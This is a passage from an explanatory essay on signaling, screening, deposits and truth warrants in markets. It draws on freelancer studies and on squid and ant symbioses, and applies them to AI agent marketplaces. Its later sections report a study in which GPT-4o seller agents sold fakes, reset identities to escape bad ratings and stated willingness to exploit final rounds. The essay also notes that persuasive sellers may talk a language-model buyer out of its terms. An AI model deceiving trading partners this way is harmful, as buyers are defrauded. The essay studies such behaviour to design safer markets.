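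Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as bidding $25.67 less (winning bids averaged $113). Between late March and July 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85. The early premium was for tailoring, while clear English, a professional tone and other general qualities had no measurable value to employers. This fits the idea that signals aimed at a single partner take more effort, since a freelancer can reuse one polished text for every job but has to tailor each proposal separately.

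The signal took little effort even before ChatGPT, when applicants spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing a proposal. But those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, and employers who hired them were more likely to get the job finished and give it five stars.

| | Before ChatGPT | Spring and summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 if written with the platform's AI tool) |
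| Value to an applicant of a higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Does more time spent go with a higher score? | Yes | Yes without the tool; with it, the reverse |
| Does a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
| Does more time spent predict a five-star job? | Yes | Yes |

Effort still predicted good work in 2024, but employers could not see it and could no longer infer it from proposals, even though proposal scores varied more than before.

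A comparison of two periods cannot show that easier writing caused the whole decline, because other things changed too. The average number of applicants per job, for example, rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they are hired less often when employers choose mainly on price, much as the best sellers leave first in Akerlof's market. Employers as a group were no worse off, because they paid 5% less in wages. The simulation assumed a complete loss of the signal, while the actual loss was partial.

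Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click, but only for workers with certain paid memberships. They compared workers with and without access, using more than five million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Using the tool made letters 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, as measured by keywords shared with the job post, and workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most. Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, although that estimate is fragile.

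After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and replies from employers fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them from letters written with it. Workers who still wrote careful letters themselves therefore lost much of the benefit. Employers with recent hiring experience reacted more strongly than others. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. Reputation may be a poor replacement for tailoring, since the characteristics employers can observe, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimate.

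Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires, the rate at which workers completed jobs, or wages during the first five months. This is consistent with the simulation, which mostly shows a change in who gets hired, but both studies use the same platform, so they do not confirm each other independently. The applicants in both studies were also people. A seller agent never had to spend a minute and a half on a tailored proposal, so buyers have even less reason to treat its prose as a sign of effort.

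### Which signals an AI agent can send

The table sorts the signals available to a seller agent by applying the separating condition. It does not report test results.

| Signal | Does a cheater pay more? | Does a cheater gain less? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, tailored text | No, it costs both almost nothing | Only if the buyer can check the claims before paying |
| Certificate from a tester | Yes, if it lacks the ability and cannot borrow it | Only if the certificate is expensive and honest agents expect more trade |
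| Computing power spent on a puzzle | No, and it may pay less | Yes, if it can exploit few partners |
| Burned money | No | Yes, if it can exploit few partners |
| Past work | Yes, if buyers can verify that the work was real | Yes, if cheating would end valuable future trade |

A certificate is the closest match to education in Spence's signaling theory, because an able agent should find the test easier. But unlike a graduate, who keeps an education, a provider can swap its model after the test. The certificate would therefore have to name the model and instructions tested, and buyers would need a way to confirm that both are still in use.

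A seller can show that it has spent computing power by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check. Like burning money, this shows only that the seller expects to earn the cost back, which a cheater with many victims also expects. The cost may even be lower for the cheater. If an honest seller pays 60 for the computation and a cheater runs it on a hijacked cloud account, the puzzle will deter honest sellers before it deters cheaters.

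A buyer learns more from the computing power a seller spends if it goes toward the buyer's own job. Suppose each applicant does the first quarter of the work, at a cost of 10, and the buyer picks one applicant in five. A seller then spends an average of 50 on applications for each contract it wins. A cheater gains 50 from the contract and breaks even. An honest seller can use the quarter it has already done, so its net cost is 40, and applying is worthwhile if it expects more than four trades with the buyer. Partial work thus shows the buyer what a tailored proposal used to show, and language models do not remove the cost of doing it. This works only if the buyer can recognise good partial work, and dishonest buyers could collect free pieces from several sellers and hire none of them.

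An honest seller earns 10 on every job that adds to its record, so past work can be a signal with a negative cost, which the proof by Számadó and colleagues allows. But a cheater can fake a payment record for almost nothing at the network fees that Ling and colleagues calculated, so past work separates honest sellers from cheaters only if buyers can tell that the customers were real.

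## Screening: terms that cheaters decline

With a costly signal the seller acts first, but in screening the chooser does, by setting terms that an honest partner will accept and a cheater will decline. The chooser then deals with whoever accepts and doesn't have to inspect anyone. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s, mainly for insurance. *Let the Right One In* (Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues, 2011) applied it to biology to explain how animals and plants acquire helpful partners that they cannot tell apart from harmful ones.

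### How an entry cost sorts partners

In the simplest game that Archetti and colleagues describe, a chooser and a potential partner each receive 0.8 if they stay apart. Half of the potential partners are good and half are bad. Entering the partnership is worth 1 to either kind, but a demanding chooser reduces that payoff by 0.1 for a good partner and by 0.8 for a bad one. A good partner would therefore receive 0.9 by entering and a bad one 0.2, so only the good partner enters.

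The chooser receives 1 from a good partner and 0.4 from a bad one, and it loses 0.05 by being demanding. The table shows its average payoff if it loses the 0.05 whether or not anyone enters.

| | Every partner enters | Only good partners enter |
|---|---|---|
| No entry cost | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Entry cost | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The chooser earns 0.05 more without the entry cost, whatever the partners do. If both sides decide at the same time, it therefore has no reason to be demanding. Every partner then enters, and the chooser earns 0.70, less than it would earn alone. If the chooser moves first and partners can see its terms, the entry cost changes who enters. The chooser then earns 0.85 by being demanding, compared with 0.70 otherwise.

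The chooser also has to stick to its terms. Once the bad partners have stayed away, dropping the entry cost would save 0.05, but bad partners that expected this would enter. A buyer agent can commit to its terms by publishing them and having ordinary software enforce them. If the terms exist only in a language model's instructions, a persuasive seller may be able to talk the model out of them.

With these payoffs, screening is worthwhile only if more than one partner in eight is bad. If more than three in four are bad, the chooser does better alone.

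The result also depends on what partners can earn elsewhere. The bad partner in the example turns down 0.2 because it has an alternative worth 0.8. An idle copy of a software agent may have no alternative. It would then enter for 0.2, and to deter it, the entry cost would have to exceed everything it could gain by entering. Honest sellers with many customers may have excellent alternatives. If a good partner could earn 0.95 elsewhere and a bad one only 0.1, the same terms would attract only bad partners.

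### Finding the best terms

A chooser usually decides how much to demand and how much to pay. Let e be the effort it demands and w the reward it offers. Archetti and colleagues write the chooser's problem as

maximise b(e) − c(w)

subject to

u(w) − v(e) ≥ A

u(w) − kv(e) < A

Here b(e) is the value of the effort to the chooser, and c(w) is what the chooser gives up to provide the reward. The reward is worth u(w) to a partner, and the partner's outside option is worth A. A good partner loses v(e) by making the effort, and a bad partner loses k times as much, where k is greater than 1. The two conditions ensure that good partners accept and bad ones decline.

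Giving good partners more than they need to accept would be a waste, so the chooser sets u(w) − v(e) equal to A. In the paper's example, effort e raises the chooser's payoff by be and lowers a good partner's by e², while the reward w raises the partner's payoff by w and lowers the chooser's by the same amount. The reward must then be A + e², which leaves the chooser with be − A − e². This is largest when e is b/2.

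Suppose b is 12, A is 4 and k is 2. The chooser demands an effort of 6 and pays 40. A good partner spends 36 on the effort and keeps 4, just enough for it to accept the deal. A bad partner would spend 72 and lose 32, so it declines. The chooser receives work worth 72 and keeps 32 after paying the partner.

Sometimes a bad partner is just less able and still worth hiring for easier work. The chooser can then offer two tasks and let each partner pick one. For this to work, each kind of partner must prefer the task meant for it to the other task and to taking neither. If half the partners are good, the best menu with the same figures is as follows.

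| | Effort | Reward | Good partner would keep | Bad partner would keep | Chooser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding task | 6 | 44 | 8 | −28 | 28 |
| Easy task | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The demanding task now pays 44 instead of 40 for the same effort, because a good partner could otherwise take the easy task and keep 8. At 44, a good partner earns the same from either task, so a tiny bonus is enough to make it choose the demanding one. Economists call the extra 4 an informational rent, which the chooser pays because it can't tell partners apart.

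The chooser also makes the easy task smaller than the effort of 3 it would ask of bad partners if it could recognise them. A larger easy task would need a larger reward, which would tempt good partners and raise the rent. With both tasks on offer, the chooser averages 20. With only the demanding task, it earns 32 half the time and its own outside option the other half, so the menu is better only if that outside option is below 8. A menu can therefore make sense for a buyer choosing between strong and weak models, but there is no reason to include an option for a seller that delivers nothing.

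If the chooser offers a badly designed menu of terms, good partners may do less work. Archetti and colleagues show that when good partners can accept easy terms meant for bad ones, natural selection favours the good partners that do, even though both sides would gain from exchanging more.

The rent may also help explain why bad partners persist. Foster and Kokko had pointed out that successful choice removes the variation that makes choosing worthwhile. In *Maintenance of variation in mutualism by screening*, Archetti (2019) modeled screening by hosts that sometimes assign the wrong costs and rewards, and found that good and bad partners can coexist indefinitely. Rewards are higher when partners vary than when they are all of one type, much as the informational rent in the example would disappear if every partner were good. Screening can still work despite the hosts' mistakes, which help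 maintain the variation that makes it useful. Yoder and Tiffin (2017) explore another explanation, in which the outcome depends on partners' signals as well as their performance.

### When choosers compete

The calculations so far assume that partners either accept one chooser's terms or stay out. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what happens when several choosers compete. In their model, insurance companies offer policies to high-risk and low-risk customers. Customers know their own risk, but companies don't. Each policy sets a price and an amount of cover, and each customer can buy only one policy.

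A single policy for everyone cannot last. Low-risk customers would subsidise high-risk ones, so a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price. Low-risk customers would switch because they are less likely to need the cover, while high-risk customers would keep the original policy, which would then lose money.

The only outcome that can be stable is a menu of policies. High-risk customers buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk, and low-risk customers buy cheaper policies with too little cover to attract high-risk customers. Low-risk customers therefore get less cover than they would if insurers could identify them directly. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that high-risk customers gain nothing from this, since they get the same policy they would get if low-risk customers did not exist.

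Screening can greatly reduce the coverage that low-risk customers get. Suppose each customer has 100, an accident costs 64, and the chance of an accident is one in two for high-risk customers and one in four for low-risk ones. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common way to model dislike of risk, the low-risk policy can cover only about 10.5 of the 64.

Even this menu may not last if few customers are high-risk. In this example, if fewer than about one in six are, a company can attract everyone with a single policy that offers more cover, because low-risk customers prefer the extra cover and subsidise the others only slightly. But a rival can then draw the low-risk customers away with a cheaper policy, as before, so no set of policies is stable.

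Buyers competing for good seller agents could face a similar problem. When cheaters are rare, a buyer that drops its entry test may draw good sellers away from buyers that keep theirs, until someone finds a profitable way to test again. Rothschild and Stiglitz show only that a stable market, as they define it, may not exist, not that markets would cycle like this.

Later theorists changed the original model's assumptions. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) note that the model often has no equilibrium and propose a different model of competition. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko found that an equilibrium always exists if companies and customers can choose what to disclose. With two types of customer, everyone buys the same basic policy, and high-risk customers also buy extra cover that they do not disclose.

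The limit of one policy per customer matters for software agents too. In the example above, a high-risk customer who could secretly buy six of the small policies would get nearly full cover at the low-risk price. A seller with several identities could similarly accept many small trial orders, unless new identities were expensive or newcomers had to pay dues.

### The squid's light organ

Archetti and colleagues' main biological example is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which hunts at night. Luminous bacteria (*Vibrio fischeri*) in its light organ cast a faint glow downwards, which helps hide the squid's silhouette. Young squid hatch without the bacteria and acquire them from seawater.

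Making light uses about a fifth of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that make no light grow faster in the laboratory. Yet researchers have found only luminous strains in wild squid. The bacteria do not glow before they enter, so the squid cannot choose them by their light.

Archetti and colleagues propose that the light organ screens the bacteria chemically. It contains enzymes that can turn oxygen into toxic compounds such as hydrogen peroxide. Luciferase, the bacterial enzyme that produces light, uses up oxygen, leaving less for making toxins. A glowing bacterium therefore protects itself by producing the light that benefits the squid. The organ should be so dangerous to a dark bacterium that the bacterium does better in open water, which corresponds to a very high k in the model.

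Part of the evidence for this comes from *Vibrio fischeri lux Genes Play an Important Role in Colonization*, in which Visick, Foster and colleagues (2000) studied mutants with defective light genes. Archetti and colleagues cite a three- to fourfold defect in these mutants' ability to colonise squid. But the timing does not fit an entry test well, because the dark bacteria got in and then declined. *Impact and Influence of the Natural Vibrio-Squid Symbiosis in Understanding Bacterial–Animal Interactions* reports that the mutants were as numerous as normal bacteria during the first 24 hours and that the difference appeared only by 48 hours.

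The dark bacteria's decline does not seem to come from a higher death rate either. Pipes and Nishiguchi (2022), in *Nocturnal Acidification*, note that squid expelled similar numbers of dark and normal bacteria each dawn, and that the cause of the decline remains unknown.

The theory also has trouble explaining what happens in squid that carry both kinds of bacteria. When glowing bacteria use up oxygen, they should protect the dark bacteria near them too. Archetti and colleagues acknowledge that dark bacteria might exploit this, and argue that the squid could not use the toxins to kill only the dark ones. In experiments, however, dark mutants declined even among glowing bacteria. Septer and Visick (2024), in *Lighting the way*, conclude that the mutants cannot freeload, and list protection from toxic oxygen compounds as only one possible benefit of making light. The squid may instead detect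 missing light and reject the dark bacteria, or blue light may affect its cells.

If the squid does reject dark bacteria after they enter, it is using something closer to the legumes' method of penalising poor suppliers. To help settle the question, Archetti and colleagues suggest letting bacteria evolve with squid whose toxic oxygen compounds have been neutralised. If screening keeps dark strains out, these squid should end up with some.

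Septer and Visick also report that swimming is the only ability known to be absolutely necessary for colonising the squid. Bacteria can swim without making light, so this requirement does not select for the service the squid needs.

Legume roots release large amounts of toxic oxygen compounds when bacteria start to enter, which some researchers interpret as a way to control entry. But peas still admit useless strains, because a test at entry cannot directly measure work that a partner has not yet begun.

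### Competition as an entry test

A host can also let potential partners compete for a place. This works best when the ability that wins the competition also benefits the host. Some acacia trees, for example, house ants that protect their leaves. A colony with many aggressive workers is better at both driving off rival colonies and defending the tree.

Archetti and colleagues compare four acacia species. In two that provide plenty of food and housing, at least 95% of trees had ants that protected them. In two that provide less, 40% to 60% of trees had ants that did not protect them. This fits the idea that more valuable rewards attract stronger competition, although the four species can differ in many other ways.

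*How to assemble a beneficial microbiome in three easy steps* (Scheuring and Yu, 2012) models competition among the bacteria on leafcutter ants. These ants grow a fungus for food and carry bacteria whose antibiotics protect it from disease. Bacteria that make no antibiotics can grow faster, but if the host provides plenty of food, the producers can make enough antibiotic to suppress them. This requires enough producers at the start; otherwise the faster growers take over.

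Worsley, Innocent and colleagues (2021), in *Competition-based screening helps to secure the evolutionary stability of a defensive microbiome*, tested parts of this theory. Adult ants coat young workers with an antibiotic-producing strain, which gives that strain the head start. The researchers fed ants glucose containing a heavy form of carbon and found that carbon in several kinds of bacteria on the ants' bodies, so the ants do not reserve their food for the helpful strain. In laboratory dishes, slow-growing antibiotic producers excluded faster-growing bacteria only if the dishes contained substances from the ants' resident strain. The results support each step of the theory, but the competition took place in dishes, not on live ants.

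The test selects bacteria that can survive antibiotics, while the ants need bacteria that make them. The two abilities usually go together, because a bacterium that made an antibiotic without resisting it would poison itself. But a bacterium can be resistant without making any. Scheuring and Yu acknowledge that such cheaters save the resources that production uses and could spread. They expect producers to survive alongside the cheaters, partly because bacteria tend to live among their own kind and partly because extra antibiotic brings less and less benefit.

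An indirect test can still be useful if what it measures is reasonably well linked to the trait that matters. Archetti and colleagues speculate that hydrogen peroxide screens out some disease-causing bacteria. In *Staphylococcus aureus*, hydrogen peroxide can activate dormant viruses in the bacterium's DNA, which then burst the cell. Such viral DNA often, but not always, contains genes that make bacteria more harmful, so the test would sometimes reject harmless bacteria or admit harmful ones. A buyer that chooses agents for contract work by their scores on logic puzzles relies on a similarly indirect test.

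### Trial orders

A small sample of the work is a more direct test. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, cite a survey which found that American companies often started with small orders when buying from suppliers in poorer countries. In Rauch and Watson's model, a company that finds a potential supplier can invest in a large project immediately, try a pilot project or look for someone else.

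Suppose a project costs 100 upfront and brings in 300 if the supplier can do it, and nothing otherwise. If the odds are even, investing immediately earns 50 on average. A pilot that reliably reveals whether the supplier is capable would avoid a loss of 100 half the time, so it is worth up to 50, minus the cost of delay. A pilot is less useful if the supplier is almost certain to succeed, and pointless if the supplier is so unpromising that the company should keep looking.

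Rauch and Watson found that buyers are more likely to start small when projects are riskier and when new suppliers are harder to find. For AI agents, fast catalogue search makes it easier to skip a doubtful seller, but trials are also cheap, so the overall effect is unclear. Rauch and Watson also note that buyers learn more from a trial that closely resembles the work they eventually want. An untested rival will find it hard to replace a supplier that has proved itself, so trials can protect established sellers as well as buyers.

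The pilot in this model reveals whether a supplier can do the work, but not whether it will stay honest. Watson also studied partnerships in which each side may betray the other. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson 1999) shows that partners who jointly decide how much to risk will start small under a strict condition on how they can renegotiate. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the best outcomes for the partners, the different types separate quickly. Rauch and Watson mention a related model by Ghosh and Ray (1996) of how people can keep cooperating when ending a partnership means finding a new partner at random.

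The table applies these ideas to the seller agents from the earlier examples and shows what a seller earns from one buyer. An honest seller charges 50 and makes a profit of 10. A trial order is a tenth of the usual size.

| Seller | Full order, paid in advance | Trial, then full order, both paid in advance | Full order, paid after a reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Cheater that cannot do the work | 50 | 5 | 0 |
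| Cheater that can do the work and waits | 50 | 51 | 10, because it has to do the work |

The trial greatly reduces what an incapable cheater can take from one buyer, but the cheater can still collect 5 from each of ten buyers and earn as much as it would from one full order. Buyers can prevent this by paying for the trial only after checking it. Paid trials are fairer to honest newcomers than unpaid ones, but a cheater can buy its sample from another seller for 5, recover the 5 from the buyer, and qualify for the full order at no net cost.

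### Payment on delivery

Paying only after checking the work would remove most of the gain from cheating, as it did for Squire's sellers with no furniture to deliver. It also shifts the risk to the seller. An honest seller spends 40 on the job and receives 50 only if the buyer pays. If more than one buyer in five refuses to pay, honest sellers lose money on average and should decline the terms. Sellers with plenty of other customers will decline at a lower rate of refusal. A buyer with no record of paying may therefore drive away the sellers it most wants to attract.

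The check can miss the quality the buyer cares about, which can easily happen with a contract summary. Payment on delivery then rewards fluent writing, and an honest seller that spends more on accuracy earns less.

### Passing the test and cheating later

A good trial can still fail to screen out cheaters. The best terms depend on k, the burden of the required effort on a bad partner divided by its burden on a good one. If a cheater runs the same model as an honest seller, k is 1, and no terms can be worth at least A to the honest seller and less than A to the cheater.

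Archetti and colleagues accept that screening solves the problem of hidden quality but only reduces that of hidden action. A partner that passes the screen can still stop doing its share, for example by switching to a cheaper model. Waiting for a large order may be harder for people who need money now than for a software agent, which costs little to keep available.

Gradually increasing order size does not remove this temptation. Suppose each order is twice as large as the last, starting at a sixteenth of the full size. By the time the buyer places a full order, it has gained only about 9 from the four smaller ones, and a cheater can take 50. For its earlier gains to cover that loss, the buyer needs small orders that add up to five full ones.

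The buyer can instead divide the job into smaller parts and check each one before paying for the next. With ten parts, an incapable cheater can take only 5. A capable cheater does best by delivering nine parts and keeping the payment for the tenth, which earns it 14 instead of the 10 it would earn by finishing the job. If nine-tenths of the job is worth nine-tenths as much as the whole, the buyer has then paid 50 for work worth 54 and still gains 4.

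More parts mean more checks. If one seller in ten takes the first payment and disappears, and each check costs 0.05, the buyer's total cost is lowest with about ten parts. The buyer then loses an average of about 0.5 per job to stolen payments and spends about the same on checks.

Dividing the work suits a stream of data requests better than a contract summary, because each answer to a data request is useful on its own. If mistakes surface long after the last payment, a buyer can hold the seller to its promise only if the seller still has something to lose by then.

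## Deposits, warranties and liability

A seller that posts a deposit hands over money before the deal, usually to a third party or a program that holds it in escrow, and forfeits it if a judge finds that the seller cheated. Unlike an entry fee, which honest sellers and cheaters both pay, a deposit is returned to honest sellers. A large deposit can therefore deter cheaters at little cost to honest sellers, provided that judges rarely punish honest sellers by mistake.

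### How large a deposit should be

A cheater gains g from a deal and loses the deposit L with probability p. Cheating loses money on average if

L > g/p

Honest sellers sometimes lose deposits too, because a judge makes a mistake or a buyer lies. If this happens in a share f of honest deals, an honest seller earns h − fL per trade and stays in the market only if

L < h/f

Some deposit meets both conditions only if g/p is less than h/f, which means that

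p/f > g/h

In the earlier examples, g is 50 and h is 10, so cheaters must lose their deposits more than five times as often as honest sellers do. In the table, honest sellers are assumed to lose theirs in 2% of deals.

| Chance that a cheater loses its deposit | Deposit must exceed | Cost of that deposit to an honest seller, per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 |
| 20% | 250 | 5 |
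| 10% | 500 | 10 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 20 |

If a cheater has a 50% chance of losing its deposit, a deposit of 120 leaves it with an average loss of 10. The same deposit costs an honest seller 2.4 per trade, out of a profit of 10. If the chance is 10%, the deposit must exceed 500 to deter cheating, which would use up the honest seller's entire profit.

A smaller deposit is enough to deter cheating by a seller that could do the work honestly, because cheating means giving up the honest profit. Such a seller prefers honesty if L exceeds (g − h)/(p − f), which is about 83 when p is 50%. A deposit of 90 would therefore keep capable sellers honest but still let in a seller that can only cheat.

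Each deal needs its own deposit. If one deposit of 120 covers twenty buyers at once, a cheater can take 1,000 from them and lose only 120. With a separate deposit for each deal, cheating loses money no matter how many victims the cheater finds. This is an advantage over an entry fee or burned money.

### Warranties as signals

A warranty is a seller's promise to pay the buyer if the product fails. The promise costs a good seller less, because its products fail less often. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) showed that buyers can also learn from what a seller declines to promise.

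Grossman first considers facts that anyone can check after the sale. In his example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and may say as little as it likes about the contents, but cannot lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, buyers infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers infer that the box is empty. Even a seller with no competitors therefore does best to reveal everything.

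Other qualities are hard to describe or check, but their results are visible. A buyer cannot easily tell how well a manufacturer built a car, but can tell whether it breaks down. A full warranty pays the whole difference in value between success and failure, so a buyer with one does not need to know how often the product fails. Grossman proved that buyers should refuse anything less than a full warranty.

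Suppose a job is worth 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and buyers would pay 60 for it with a full warranty of 60. Suppose one seller instead charges 50 and promises to pay only 30 on failure. It gives up 10 on every sale and saves 30 on every failure, so the seller earns more this way only if it fails more than one time in three. But a buyer that pays 50 to such a seller receives less than 50 on average, including the warranty payments, so the buyer should decline.

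Spence had also modelled warranties as signals, but buyers in that model need to know how warranties relate to quality across many competing sellers. In Grossman's model, buyers can assess a single new seller by working out what quality of seller would gain from making its offer. This would be useful in agent markets with many newcomers. However, the model assumes that sellers know their own quality, and an agent that overestimates its ability may offer a generous warranty in good faith.

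Both sides must also be able to observe a failure. In Grossman's main model the buyer cannot cause one, but a buyer agent that gives vague instructions might make a good seller fail. Grossman doubted that careless buyers explain why warranties are not more common, because insurers cover many risks that sellers do not. People can buy health insurance, for example, but usually not from their doctor.

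A seller pays out on a warranty for every failure, including honest ones, so f is the honest seller's failure rate. If that rate is 2%, a warranty of 60 costs an honest seller 1.2 per job. If honest sellers fail at one job in five and a cheater always fails, p/f is exactly five. In that case, no warranty can both deter the cheater and leave honest sellers a profit unless the price rises above 50.

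Grossman also assumes that the seller pays what it promised, but an agent with a disposable identity can promise to pay 60 and then disappear. Legal liability, which makes a seller compensate its victims even if it never promised to, has the same weakness. Liability rules have kept some simulated markets of AI experts from breaking down, but a real buyer has to find the agent's owner, and an owner with assets of 30 can pay no more than 30. A deposit avoids this problem because the seller has already handed over the money.

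### Truth warrants with human buyers

A truth warrant is a deposit that a seller stakes on a particular claim. A buyer that finds the claim false can pay a fee to challenge it and collect the deposit. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested the idea with 250 human buyers over about 5,000 rounds of sales and concluded that staked claims limit deception. Their working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives details of what appears to be the same experiment.

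Half the participants shopped in a market that had only seller ratings, and half in one where sellers could also offer warrants. Each participant faced seven automated sellers for up to seven rounds and could buy up to three products per round. Every advertisement promised high quality, and sellers could erase bad ratings for free by switching to a new brand.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
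|---|---|---|
| Delivers low quality without a warrant | 8 | −4 |
| Delivers high quality without a warrant | 4 | 4 |
| Delivers high quality with a warrant | 6 | 2 |
| Delivers low quality with a warrant and loses the challenge | 2 | 2, before the challenge fee |

Warranted products sold for 12 instead of 10, and the deposit was 8. By the working paper's formula, the deposit should have exceeded 10, the price minus the cost of a low-quality product. A cheater that lost a challenge therefore still made 2. The deposit was large enough to deter a seller that could earn 6 honestly, but not one that could only cheat.

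The next table shows averages implied by the working paper's regressions. The sales figures are for a seller whose rating is zero.

| | Units sold per round | Round of first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Market without warrants | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| Warranted products | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| Unwarranted products in the same market | 0.19 | 6.6 |

Buyers clearly preferred warranted products, which helped sellers without a record get started faster. But sellers without warrants lost more sales than sellers with warrants gained, so total sales were 11.4% lower than in the market without warrants. Warranted products cost 20% more while buyers' budgets stayed the same, so a buyer that chose only warranted products could afford a sixth fewer. *Steering in Online Markets*, by Barach, Golden and Horton, reports a similar pattern in an online labour market. When the platform offered a money-back guarantee on some sellers'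 work, buyers moved strongly towards those sellers, but overall sales did not rise.

Buyers in the warrant market were also worse off than those who had only ratings. They paid the higher price, and some challenged true claims and lost the fee. The working paper emphasises that a warrant raised sales nearly twice as much as one unit of rating did. That comparison is weak evidence of the value of a long record, because ratings accumulate, while a warrant is either present or absent.

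The sellers in the working paper followed seven fixed scripts. One always cheated, and another was honest until the penultimate round. Some changed quality after a sale, so the number of false claims could depend on what people bought, but no seller could decide to become honest because of the warrants. The working paper reports fewer false claims in the warrant market but does not yet test the difference statistically. The experiment is therefore better evidence of buyers' preferences than of whether warrants deter cheating.

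The dissertation *Truth warrants* reports three large social media studies in which people shared better-quality news when they could stake money on its accuracy. But AEI, an American think tank, points out that such a warrant can also make a lie more convincing until someone challenges it. In Mehta and colleagues' market, a warrant raised the price a cheater could charge, so the deposit had to outweigh a larger gain.

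### A market made up entirely of AI agents

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested truth warrants with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. (They describe the sellers in Mehta and colleagues' experiment as language models, so the published version may have differed from the working paper.) In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. They ran each version five times.

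For each product sold,

seller's profit = P − C − δE

buyer's gain = V − P + δ(E − K)

The price P and the deposit E depend on the quality the seller advertises. The cost C and the buyer's value V depend on the quality the seller delivers. K is the fee for a challenge, and δ is 1 if a challenge succeeds and 0 otherwise.

A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller who sells a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4. If the seller warrants the fake, the seller risks $8. If the buyer then pays the $1 fee and wins, the seller loses $2 overall and the buyer gains $3.

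In each round, sellers choose what to make, what to advertise and whether to attach warrants. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price, the seller's ratings and any warrant. They discover the true quality after paying, then rate the seller and can challenge a warranted claim. The simulation settles each challenge by comparing the claim with the product, without error. A seller that can make high-quality products should prefer honesty to a warranted fake if buyers challenge more than one fake in four. Warranted fakes become unprofitable only if buyers challenge more than three in four.

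Lei and colleagues first studied how sellers treat reputation when there are no warrants. They interviewed every seller in every round and kept the questions out of the sellers' memories. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploitative answer.

| Situation in the interview | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close and delete all reputations | 100% |
| The seller has many bad reviews for fraud and can start again under a new identity | 63.4% |
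| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4% |
| The seller can cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16.2% |

These answers are to hypothetical questions with two options, so they overstate what sellers did unprompted. Every seller said it would sell low-quality goods in a final round, but fakes made up only 26% of listings over the whole market. Sellers reset their identities at about 11 of 100 opportunities per run. The price-cutting question is also ambiguous, since an honest newcomer might cut prices too.

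Lei and colleagues then compared markets with and without warrants, first under ordinary conditions and then after posting bad financial news in a channel where sellers could talk to each other. In one message, platform costs had risen to more than half of revenue; in another, competitors had cut their prices by about a fifth; and in a third, the seller could not afford a loan payment due in seven days. The table gives averages per run, and the first figure in each pair is for the market without warrants.

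| Condition | Fakes sold | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 45.8 → 14.0 | $1,234 → $1,625 | $776 → $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 → 0.0 | $1,506 → $1,584 | $1,432 → $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 → 8.0 | $1,449 → $1,530 | $1,351 → $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 → 1.0 | $1,543 → $1,575 | $1,447 → $1,565 |

Markets with warrants had fewer fakes and higher total gains in every condition, though the drop in fakes during the price war was well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warrants by squeezing the profit from honest sales. But the simulation fixes all prices, so the squeeze existed only in the message. The ordinary runs also had no channel for sellers to talk, so the first row is not a fair baseline for the others. The missing channel may be why markets without warrants had far fewer fakes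 under pressure than in the ordinary runs.

Sellers lost no deposits in the reported totals, so forfeited deposits do not explain the improvement. In the ordinary runs with warrants, the 14 fakes earned sellers $84, or exactly $6 each, which is the profit on a fake that nobody successfully challenges. The fakes sold under pressure also earned $6 each. Either cheaters did not warrant their fakes or buyers did not challenge them.

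A cheater could do this because buyers had more money than they could spend and bought everything on sale, warranted or not. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller that cares only about profit would then sell nothing but unwarranted fakes. The GPT-4o sellers mostly did not, perhaps because their instructions described honest warrants as profitable and warned of penalties for misleading ones. The sellers also used more of their budgets when warrants were available, spending about $1,650 on production instead of $1,150, so part of the gain came from making more products. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be quicker to find the strategy of selling unwarranted fakes.

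Buyers can close this loophole by refusing high-quality claims that have no warrant. Lei and colleagues show that honest sellers then attach warrants, because they cannot sell high-quality products without them. Cheaters, in turn, cannot profit from selling fakes. A voluntary deposit thus depends on partner choice. The ratings had no effect on sales in this simulation either, so its results do not show how well reputation works when buyers act on it.

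### Who decides whether a seller cheated

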